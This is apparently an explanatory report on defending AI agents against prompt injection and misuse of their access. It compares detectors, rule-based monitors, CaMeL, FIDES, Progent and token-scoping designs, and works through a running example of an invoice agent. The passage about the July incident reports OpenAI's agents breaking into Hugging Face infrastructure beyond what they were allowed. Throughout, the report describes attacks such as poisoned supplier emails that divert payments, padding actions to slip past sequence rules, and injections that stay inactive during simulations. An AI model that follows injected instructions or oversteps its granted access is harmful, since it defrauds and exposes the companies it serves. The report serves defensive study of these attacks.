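In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, a rule language for describing attacks that emerge only across a series of harmless-looking actions (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*). Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* traces the idea to Snort, YARA and Sigma, which let security teams share rules for spotting suspicious network traffic, malicious files and log entries. Quarry is free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence.

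One of Quarry's example rules covers stolen passwords. An agent may read a file of credentials or send a request to an outside server, but Quarry raises an alarm if the request comes within four steps of the reading. It turns the rule into a finite-state machine, a simple program that tracks which stage of a pattern has been reached. Reading the credentials moves the machine to a second stage, and an outside request within the next four steps completes the pattern. Rules can also use classifiers and language models, for instance to judge whether an image contains hidden instructions. The alarm identifies the operations that caused it, so an analyst can check why it was raised more easily than with a text detector that gives only a score.

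By comparison, Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes an open format with more than 400 rules, each matching a pattern in a particular field, such as the model's input or a tool call's arguments. These rules are simpler to write and test, but the invoice theft would be hard to detect with them because the main clue is the order of events.

An attacker who knows about the four-step window can evade a sequence rule by having the agent do five harmless things between reading the passwords and sending them. A longer window would catch this but produce more false alarms, because coding agents routinely read configuration files and contact outside servers. Cisco published its rules, so attackers can read them. Customers can write private rules, and probably should, because only they know that their invoice agent has no reason to email one supplier about another's invoices.

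Quarry can examine stored logs or watch a running agent, but it doesn't block anything itself. Other software decides whether to warn someone, stop the action or quarantine it. Quarry's developers advise having a person review any rule written by a language model before it can trigger a block.

Tenet Security is a startup with $6 million in seed funding. Its founders, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, helped build Cisco's AI Defense, the product line in which Cisco already uses Quarry. Tenet says it doesn't rely on rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Tenet Security Emerges From Stealth With $6 Million Seed Funding*, a sensor follows the agent's activity in the operating system, its network and API calls, and the model's reasoning. When something looks suspicious, Tenet simulates what the agent is likely to do next and can stop it before the harmful step. Tenet also says the customer gets a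 trace explaining why it blocked the action.

In the invoice theft, Tenet might intervene after the second step, if its simulation showed the agent about to email the list to a stranger. That would be better than an alarm after the email had gone. But an agent's next action often depends on text it hasn't read yet, such as a web page that the first instruction tells it to open, and a simulation can't include that text. An attacker might also write instructions that take effect only outside a simulation. The conditional injections against MELON worked in roughly this way, and MELON, like Tenet, checked the agent's tool calls, not the wording of the text. Tenet hasn't published enough detail to tell whether the trick would work on its product.

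### Evidence for the behaviour products

Cisco presents the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of the problem. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and most of them looked like normal operations. But Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* that Cisco had not run Quarry on the real logs. Cisco instead used the published timeline to work out where its rules might have raised an alarm. This is easier than detection because the people choosing the rules already know what happened. It also doesn't show how many alarms the same rules would raise in an ordinary week.

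Tenet's evidence consists of its own accounts of its customers. A legal company with $1 billion in annual recurring revenue went from two agent deployments to more than twenty in six months, and Tenet says it blocked more than ten attempted attacks there. The only attack it specifies was cross-site scripting, an older kind of web attack. At another large company, Tenet found that an agent had wasted tens of thousands of dollars on unnecessary model use over a weekend, but this was a runaway agent, not an injection. Tenet doesn't give the number of false alarms or say how anyone would know about attacks it missed, and its announcement cites no outside test.

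Tenet's researchers also say they demonstrated "agentjacking", their name for what is essentially indirect prompt injection, in more than 100 company environments. Like Capsule's discoveries, this is evidence that the attack works, but not that Tenet's product stops it.

Quarry is easier to test independently because its code is open. A university or a competitor could run it on recorded agent sessions, count the false alarms and attack it with full knowledge of its rules. A buyer considering a closed product can ask for a trial on the buyer's own logs, with some planted attacks, and for permission to publish the results. The base-rate arithmetic also applies to behaviour detectors. One that wrongly flags one task in 200 has the same 0.5% false positive rate as the text detector, but it would raise fewer false alarms because there are fewer tasks than tool results.

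Even a very good behaviour detector would have trouble detecting a diverted payment, because the agent takes the same steps in the same order as it would to pay an honest supplier. A product that had learned the agent's usual behaviour might flag the first payment to a new account, but a fixed check against the accounts on file would flag it every time.

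## Enforcing fixed rules on the agent's actions

A rule that the agent may pay only accounts already on file works whatever an email says, whereas a detector has to recognize a thief's email among thousands of honest ones. With such a rule, the defender has to work out what the worst possible text could make the agent do, instead of judging whether each text is malicious.

Such a check is an action rule, a fixed condition that code applies to a tool call before the call runs. Narisetty and colleagues call such defences out-of-band, because the decision happens outside the text that an attacker can write to. Research designs of this type have done much better than detectors in tests, though nobody has yet attacked them as hard. They also block a lot of legitimate work. Most of the similar startup products still leave some decisions to a model.

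### The reference monitor

J. P. Anderson described the component that applies such rules in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every use of a protected resource against a policy. It has to meet three requirements, which Narisetty and colleagues use as a checklist for agent defences:

1. The system must always invoke it. If the agent can also reach the payments system through a shell command, the rule protects only the payments that happen to pass through it.
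2. It must be tamperproof. Neither the model nor anything the model reads may change the check or the data behind it. If the invoice agent has a tool for editing the supplier register, an injected line can have it add the thief's account first and pay it second.
3. It must be small enough to verify. A person can read a ten-line payment rule and confirm that it is right, but nobody can do that with a language model.

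A request can also change after it has been approved but before it is carried out. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses this by tying each approval to one exact request. The software writes out the recipient, the user, the session and every other relevant detail in a fixed form, then uses a secret key to compute a code from that text. A separate program, the only one able to call outside services, recomputes the code before it acts. If even one character of the recipient's address has changed, the codes differ and the program does nothing.

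In Ma and Schmid's example, an agent sends an invoice to a manager for approval. The model receives only a reference to the invoice, such as INV_42, and a short summary in which the software has replaced any account numbers with tokens. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, this design cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 70% to 61%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that the user wanted every action the policy permits, so someone still has to write a good policy.

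### Rules for each tool call

The simplest policies apply to one tool call at a time. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule has a tool, a verdict of "allow" or "forbid", and conditions on the tool's arguments. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. A blocked call can stop the agent, go to the user for a decision, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

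No company can write separate rules for every request its employees might type, so Progent has a language model write them. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It then proposes changes as tool results come in, and by that stage an attacker may be influencing it. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

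A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy can't allow anything the old one didn't unless a person approves the change or a setting the company has chosen permits it.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. One task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack. Progent needs approval to add the tools for this task. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policy follows that instruction and tries to add permission to send email, this change also needs approval, and the approver can refuse.

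On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. For that test, the researchers had the approver accept every request to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0% depended on GPT-4o writing sensible rules. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, the rate was zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

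Progent treats any narrower policy as safe, but a narrower policy can be unsafe for the invoice agent. The clerk's request gives no account numbers, so the first policy may allow a payment to any account. The policy-writing model then reads the poisoned email and narrows the rule to the account it finds there. The solver accepts the change because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, and the agent can now pay only the thief. This attack stays within the permissions the task needs, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover such attacks.

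Progent also accepts generic policies, which a company writes by hand and the model cannot override. One line would be enough to stop the diverted payment:

`forbid schedule_payment when not (account in approved_accounts)`

The company has to supply the list.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

Under per-call rules, the agent still reads untrusted text and decides what to do next in the same prompt. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

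When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller commands to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and have it summarized. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to display `$VAR2`. It receives none of the email's text, so instructions in the email can't redirect it. Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only when the quarantined model is sorting text into fixed categories and the controller has confirmed that the answer is one of them.

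Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, makes the assistant worse to use, and fails if a user pastes hostile text into a request. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more specific flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can make it return a different address. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though it never reads the attacker's text.

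For the invoice agent, the pattern would stop an email from adding a new action, such as mailing out all the unpaid invoices, but not from diverting the payment, because the account number still comes from the email.

### Labels that follow the data

To catch that case, the software has to track where the account number came from. It can do this with a provenance label, a tag that records the origin of a piece of data and stays attached to it. Narisetty and colleagues trace the underlying principle to K. J. Biba, who proposed in 1977 that a program that has read less trustworthy data should lose the right to change more trustworthy data.

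Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this into an agent at Microsoft and named it FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

- integrity(x + y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted
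- readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Chloe may read a price list, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. It allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the action's arguments are trusted. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The second check limits leaks even when an attacker has influenced the agent.

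Applied simply, these rules would disable most agents. Nobody can tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer must carry the labels of everything in the prompt. After the invoice agent reads one supplier's email, all its later tool calls are untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's design, and showing the planning model only the trusted ones. The planning model can also send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker may control that answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a company might reasonably let the agent act on it.

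With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks on AgentDojo. The benchmark's scoring recorded three, but they inspected these and judged that none was a real success. They had labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack could arrive with a trusted label. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

The checks sharply reduced task completion with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 75% of office tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 52.5% and 59%. The fairer comparison may be with an ordinary agent under the same checks, which completed only 37.5% of banking tasks and 37% of office tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables better than GPT-4o and widened FIDES's lead.

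### The invoice agent in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with labelled data. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, records which values derive from which others, and checks a rule before each tool call. If the invoice agent worked this way, it would handle a payment run roughly as follows.

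**The plan.** The clerk types: pay the invoices that came in this week. The privileged model reads that sentence and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes something like this:

```
emails = read_inbox(since="Monday")
for email in emails:
    bill = quarantined_model(
        "Extract supplier, invoice number, amount and account", email)
    schedule_payment(bill.supplier, bill.number,
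                     bill.amount, bill.account)
```

The program contains no step that sends email. Even if a supplier's message tells the agent to forward the unpaid invoices, the agent will not forward them, because the program was complete before the agent opened the message.

The interpreter fetches the emails and labels them untrusted. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the poisoned email and extracts the thief's account number as `bill.account`. The number would pass a format check, but the interpreter records that it came from an email and keeps it labeled untrusted.

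**The check.** Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter applies the company's rule to the values and their labels:

```
before schedule_payment(supplier, number, amount, account):
    if account is not in supplier_register[supplier]:
        reject the payment
    else if amount is untrusted
            and amount differs from accounts_system[number].amount:
        hold the payment for a clerk
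    else:
        allow the payment
```

The thief's account is not in the register, so the interpreter rejects the payment. The rule checks only the accounts listed for the named supplier. If it checked a single list of all approved accounts, a dishonest supplier already on file could collect money owed to another.

CaMeL can also prompt the user to approve an unrecognized value. That suits an email to a new address, but it would be a poor choice for a payment to a new account. A clerk who sees "Pay £8,200 to Acme's new account?" can't tell from the prompt whether the account is really Acme's, and invoice fraud relies on that. It's safer to reject the payment and make somebody change the register through a separate procedure, such as phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

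In this example, Progent's one-line rule, or a few lines of the company's own code, would have stopped the same payment by checking it against the register, without any labels. Labels are more useful where no register exists. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to email a report to an auditor. The agent should send it if the clerk typed the auditor's address, which makes the address trusted, but not if the address appears only in a supplier's message. A rule that checks only the finished call can't distinguish these cases, because the address is the same in both.

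### Results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL, nevertheless states that prompt injection is not yet solved.

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence. Progent lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL needs a model that can write correct programs, and most of the five were small and cheap, so CaMeL might reduce task completion less with a leading 2026 model.

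CaMeL's planner also needs to know the structure of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that handles a result before the result exists. An ordinary agent can call the tool and work out the structure from the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk? (2026)*, which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output to the benchmark. The paper describes this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

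*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median task. The delay can be a bigger problem than the extra tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured averages of 165 and 105 seconds per task with CaMeL on two models, at least ten times as long as the same agents took with no defence. A three-minute delay is acceptable for a weekly payment run but probably too long for a customer on a support line.

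Tests of all these designs used mainly fixed lists of attacks, the kind of test that had made detectors look good. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent security tools on out-of-band rules, reported an independent test of Progent with an attack written to beat it. The attack described the malicious action as a routine, already authorized step to try to get Progent's policy-writing model to permit it. The team ran everything three times. Utility here means legitimate tasks completed during the standard attack.

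| Application | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Utility, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its polite wording, meant to look harmless to the policy-writing model, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The result is encouraging compared with the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke more than 90% of the time, but this attack, a single handwritten template with no automated search, was far weaker than theirs.

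The study was also small. It covered eight user tasks per application and one agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is so weak that it followed none of the injections in the office tasks even without a defence. The same model wrote Progent's policies, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o, which may explain some of the lost utility. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. LaunchSafe did not test attacks that use only actions the policy already permits, such as a diverted payment, but says it will study them next.

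### Who writes the rules, and who labels the data

CaMeL requires users to write security policies and keep them up to date, as its creators concede. This makes Willison "deeply nervous", because after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud. Asking users to approve more actions wouldn't solve this, since people soon approve requests out of habit.

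The payment rule is relatively easy to apply because most companies already keep a supplier register and have someone responsible for it. For many other actions, nobody has written down what is allowed. A company may have no list of the people its sales agent can email, for example, and a list that is a week out of date will block real customers. The payment rule also shifts the attack to employees, since a thief's obvious next step is to persuade one of them to register a new account.

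Developers need to assign labels as carefully as they write rules. Most designs label everything the user types as trusted, including text pasted from elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. Some data is hard to label even for a careful developer. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could trust a sender's address if the mail system has authenticated it. That is reasonable for the address, but it doesn't make the message trustworthy. A thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox also sends authenticated email, and a colleague may forward a message written entirely by a stranger.

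### What rules and labels miss

Labels follow data that the agent copies or transforms, but information can also escape through the agent's choices. If the agent sends a reminder only when a customer's balance is overdue, anyone who sees the reminder arrive learns that the balance is overdue, even if the message contains no private figures. This kind of leak is called a side channel. CaMeL's creators demonstrated two against their own system, one of which reveals information by making the program fail at a chosen point. Costa and colleagues deliberately accept this gap in FIDES, because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something private. Side channels usually leak small facts, so they matter more for an agent that handles medical records than for one that pays suppliers.

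A more common difficulty is that the agent's job may require it to act on untrusted data. The amount on an invoice comes from the supplier's email, so a strict rule that every argument must be trusted would block every payment. The invoice agent can avoid this by checking the amount against a second copy in the accounts system, but many tasks have no second copy. If a user asks an agent to add any meeting requests in the inbox to the calendar, the time and place exist only in the email, and the agent must either accept them or ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, and nobody has a general account of which of these tasks an agent can do safely.

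Requests like "Do what this email says" are even harder to handle. CaMeL's planner can't write a complete program without reading the email, and reading it would defeat the purpose of the design. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were requests to read a file and follow its instructions, which it blocked as intended. Progent can widen its policy with approval, but the approver then has to make the judgment that the detector couldn't. When Ma and colleagues tested requests like this, attacks on Progent rarely succeeded, partly because its policies often allowed only reading, which also prevented the agent from doing what the user asked.

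None of these designs protects the text that an agent shows to people. A poisoned email can still make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. If a clerk reads in the summary that the supplier has confirmed its new account by phone, the clerk may personally add the thief to the register, even though every rule is working as written.

### What the startups ship

The startups' products often sit between the model's request and the tool, as a reference monitor does. Some use a rule to decide whether to allow the request, while others use another model.

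*ClawGuard*, Capsule Security's free plug-in for the open-source agent OpenClaw, uses a second language model to judge the agent's tool calls. According to its documentation, the plug-in pauses each call and sends it to that model with up to 2,000 words of recent conversation. The model returns a verdict and a risk level from "none" to "critical", and code blocks the call if the level is "high" or "critical". The default list of risks includes stolen passwords, deleted files and data sent to outsiders, but not payments to the wrong account.

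ClawGuard can judge situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which is an advantage on an employee's laptop, where an agent might do almost anything. But it has weaknesses that a fixed rule doesn't. It forwards user and assistant messages to the judge but apparently not tool results, such as the supplier's email. This makes the judge harder to manipulate but prevents it from tracing an account number to its source. In a long session, the plug-in drops the oldest messages, so the judge may not receive the user's original request. ClawGuard meets the first of Anderson's requirements, at least for calls that trigger the hook, but nobody can verify the judge itself.

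Capsule's commercial product also relies on models. In Help Net Security's launch report, the investor Damien Henault described them as Guardian Agents that "protect AI with AI". They are small enough to answer quickly, which matters at a hook like Copilot Studio's, where ClawGuard's default limit of 15 seconds would be far too long. Willison objects to relying on models for protection, arguing that an attacker needs only the 1% of attempts that a 99% accurate model gets wrong.

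Invariant Labs, which the security company Snyk bought in June 2025, came closer to the research designs. *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs (2025)* lists AgentDojo among Invariant Labs' published work. The company's Guardrails software applies rules at a gateway, so a customer can add them by changing the address an agent uses to reach its model and tools. Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* gives an example rule that, without using a model, checks the recipient of each outgoing email against a pattern for the company's own addresses and stops the email if they don't match.

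A second example from Invariant blocks an outgoing email if the agent has already read the inbox and a detector finds an injection in what it read. The order of events is fixed, but an attack that gets past the detector also gets past the rule. A customer could delete the detector's line so that the rule checked only the order of events. The rule would then block an attack however it was worded, but it would also stop the agent from sending email after reading any, which is most of an email assistant's job. CaMeL's labels avoid that choice because they distinguish a recipient the user typed from one that came from a message.

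Even specialists make mistakes in rules. When Invariant Labs launched Guardrails, its announcement included a rule to catch email going outside the company, with this pattern for the address:

`.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`

In this notation, square brackets match a single character, so the pattern tests only the first letter after the @ sign. An email to a gmail.com address triggers the rule, but one to an outlook.com address doesn't, because "o" is one of the letters in "ourcompany". Another rule in the same announcement avoids this mistake. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so an attacker who finds it can rely on it. But anyone who reads the line can also find the mistake and fix it permanently, which is the benefit of Anderson's third requirement.

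Snyk's later products combine fixed rules with machine-learning detectors. *From Code to Agents* (Huszcza, 2025) introduced Agent Guard for the coding tool Cursor. Agent Guard can block, clean up or quarantine what an agent does. A broader product for coding agents, available since 29 June, blocks destructive actions before they run (Snyk, 2026). Buyers of either product would need to know which method handles the actions that matter most.

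Other startups have adopted single ideas from the research. Archestra offers the dual-model design, which Chi, in *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, says keeps prompt injection from reaching the tools. This is true of injected instructions, but the flaw that Google DeepMind found still applies if the channel between the two models can carry an account number. Adversa AI publishes SecureClaw, a set of rule-based controls for OpenClaw, described in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw*. It is separate from Ma and Schmid's design of the same name.

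| Design or product | What makes the decision | Tracks where data came from | Diverted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules, mostly written by a model | No | Stopped if the company adds a register rule |
| Dual-model design | Fixed separation of the two models | Only by keeping it in variables | Not stopped |
| FIDES | Rules on labels | Yes | Stopped if the account must be trusted |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and rules on labels | Yes | Stopped by the register rule |
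| ClawGuard | A second model | No | Depends on the model's judgement |
| Invariant, recipient rule | A rule | No | Stopped by a similar rule for accounts |
| Invariant, inbox rule | A rule that consults a detector | Only the order of events | Depends on the detector |
| Snyk Agent Guard | Rules and detectors | Reconstructs the sequence of actions | Depends on which one applies |

One practical reason startups haven't simply sold CaMeL is that developers have to rebuild an agent to use it, which customers whose agents run inside Copilot Studio or Agentforce can't do. Capsule advertises that its product needs no gateway and no changes to the agent's code. But Progent can also be added to an existing agent, so the need to rebuild doesn't explain why so many products rely on a model's judgement.

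The likelier explanation is that a model works on the first day, because a vendor can install it without knowing anything about the customer's suppliers. A payment rule is useless until somebody connects it to the supplier register and decides who may change it. That work is dull, different at every company and hard to show in a demonstration, but for an agent that moves money it is worth more than a better judge.

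## Limiting an agent's credentials, permissions and tools

A payment rule restricts only the payment tool, but the invoice agent may also hold a password that gives access to the whole accounts system. An attacker who controls the agent can try to do anything that password allows. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, so that a successful attack does less damage.

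### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case from the 1970s. The timesharing company Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

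According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have passed one for the billing file unless the user already had it.

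The invoice agent is a confused deputy when it uses the clerk's access to follow instructions in a stranger's email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents. A user asks the first agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The first agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payments system receives a valid credential and pays, because it can check who is calling but not whether a stranger's email prompted the call.

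Hardy could work out which permission had made the compiler unsafe. This is harder with an agent because its choice of action depends on everything in its prompt. Testing it with one set of emails doesn't show what it will do with the same permissions and different emails, so it is safer to assume that it may use any permission it has.

### How agents get access today

Many agents use a shared API key, a long string that a program sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, often for months. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an "antipattern" because they don't identify the agent and are hard to replace. If five agents share a key, the log can't show which of them made a payment, and cancelling the key stops all five.

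Other agents use an employee's own login. With the clerk's login, the invoice agent can do everything the clerk can, which may include editing the supplier register and opening files unrelated to invoices. The log shows the clerk's name on every payment, including any that a thief caused.

A service account belongs to software, so a company can restrict it or switch it off without locking out an employee. But everyone who uses the agent often shares one service account, which needs enough access for the most senior of them. A junior clerk may then be able to get the agent to do something they couldn't do themselves, even without an outside attacker.

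Surveys suggest that companies often don't consistently enforce their policies for AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of organizations require a unique identity for each agent and enforce the requirement, while another 32.2% require one but enforce it inconsistently. Alger's *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (2026) reports that a third of agents have least-privilege access, although 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

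### An identity for each agent and a token for each task

Engineers have mostly agreed on a better procedure, though few companies seem to use all of it. Kasselman and colleagues work for OpenAI, Okta, Amazon's cloud business and three other companies, and their draft relies on existing standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a basis for its own. For the invoice agent, the procedure would go roughly like this:

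1. **Give the agent its own identity.** The agent gets one permanent identifier and a cryptographic credential that proves the identifier is its own. The credential expires soon and renews automatically. The program around the model holds it, and the model never receives it, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.
2. **Record whom the agent acts for.** The agent sends its own credential and the clerk's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, this token names the user and the agent in separate fields. The payments system can then check the rights of both, and its log shows that the agent made the payment for that clerk.
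3. **Limit the token to the task.** The token lists the permitted actions and expires when the task should be finished. An ordinary permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify a recipient or a purpose, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add such details.
4. **Give any sub-agent less.** If the invoice agent passes the job of reading emails to another agent, that agent gets a token for reading only.
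5. **Revoke access when the task ends or something goes wrong.** The company suspends the agent's identity, cancels its tokens and those of its sub-agents, and keeps the records.

The agent can do only what the clerk's rights, the agent's own rights and the task's limits all allow:

permitted actions = clerk's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task limits

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a standard token can record each transfer of authority, from user to agent to sub-agent, without reducing the permissions passed on. One way to reduce them is to request a weaker token from the authorization server at each step, which gives the company central control but adds a delay, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025).

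An agent can also narrow a token without contacting a server if the token is a macaroon, which carries a list of restrictions and a signature. To add a restriction, the agent computes

new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

The agent passes on the new signature but not the old one. The sub-agent can't recover the old signature because the HMAC calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so it can add more restrictions but can't remove any. The service that issued the token has the original secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. This protects the invoice agent only if the payments system can check restrictions such as "registered suppliers only".

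Someone also has to turn "pay the invoices that came in this week" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues leave this step out of their draft. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes research systems that pick permissions by comparing the meaning of each permission with that of the task. If the system picks too many, cryptography will protect the list but won't correct it. The invoice agent does the same job every week, so its owner can write the list once by hand. A general office assistant is much harder to limit in this way.

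Short-lived tokens are a good defence against theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. They also help companies that forget to remove old agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security, a startup that sells agent identity products, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. However, short-lived tokens do less against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can misuse a valid token within seconds.

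Revoking a token may not stop work that has already begun. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can continue after the main agent changes its plan, and that a queued action can outlast its approval. When the company suspects an attack, it therefore needs to cancel scheduled payments as well as revoke tokens.

### What an attacker could still do to the invoice agent

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent this token for a payment run:

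```
acting for:  clerk 17
agent:       invoice-agent
may read:    inbox, open invoices, supplier register
may pay:     registered suppliers, up to £10,000 per payment
             and £150,000 per day
expires:     in 30 minutes
```

The agent can't edit the register or send email, because the task requires neither. The company can also change the payment tool so that it takes a supplier number and looks up the bank account in the register. The tool call then has no field for an account number from an email. This uses part of Hardy's idea, since the agent can refer only to suppliers the company has already approved.

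The payments system, or a gateway that holds the password for that system, must enforce these limits. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, an attacker can try to get the model to ignore them.

An attacker who controls the agent can no longer send money to a new account, but can still cause trouble:

- The agent might pay a real supplier twice, too early or too much. A dishonest registered supplier could profit from this.
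- It might skip an invoice, so that a supplier cuts off deliveries.
- It might still write a false summary that persuades the clerk to register a thief's account.
- Any tool that loads web addresses could still leak invoices, so the company should remove it for this task.

A limit on the daily total matters as much as the limit on each payment. Without it, an agent could spend £2 million in 200 payments of £10,000, each within the limit. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of permitted actions one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. A program can add up payments, but it is much harder to decide when an agent has read too much across a calendar, an inbox and a customer list.

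*Bounded Agents* proposes keeping a history and a budget for each session. According to Zhou and Zhang, its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one action at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous payments could each fit within the remaining budget but together exceed it.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Surapani and colleagues suggest sorting an agent's actions by risk. The agent could read low-risk data using a token with narrow permissions, and a log would record its activity. A server would check medium-risk actions against a policy, and a person would approve payments, deletions, permission changes, software releases and messages to outsiders. But an invoice agent's whole job is to make payments, so the company has to decide which ones need a person's approval.

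Suppose the agent pays 120 invoices a day and makes four tool calls for each: it reads the email, looks up the invoice, schedules the payment and updates the accounts. On a typical day, six payments exceed £10,000 and two others go to bank accounts added or changed in the past month. A careful check takes two minutes.

| What needs approval | Requests per day | Time for careful checks |
|---|---|---|
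| Every tool call | 480 | 16 hours |
| Every payment | 120 | 4 hours |
| Payments over £10,000 or to a new or changed account | 8 | 16 minutes |

The first policy would take 16 hours a day, so the clerk will approve most requests without reading them. The second takes half a working day and is very dull. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the clerk will see a fraudulent one about every 83 working days, after roughly four months of correctly approving every request. The third policy leaves the clerk time to phone a supplier. It also lets 112 payments through without a human check, which is acceptable only because the token limits where they can go and their total value.

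Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests cause fatigue and encourage people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. This is very plausible, but they don't measure how often people approve a harmful action by habit. A company can measure this by occasionally sending its payment clerks a test payment with a wrong amount and counting how many they approve. That count would be more useful than the total number of requests they approve, since nearly all real requests deserve approval.

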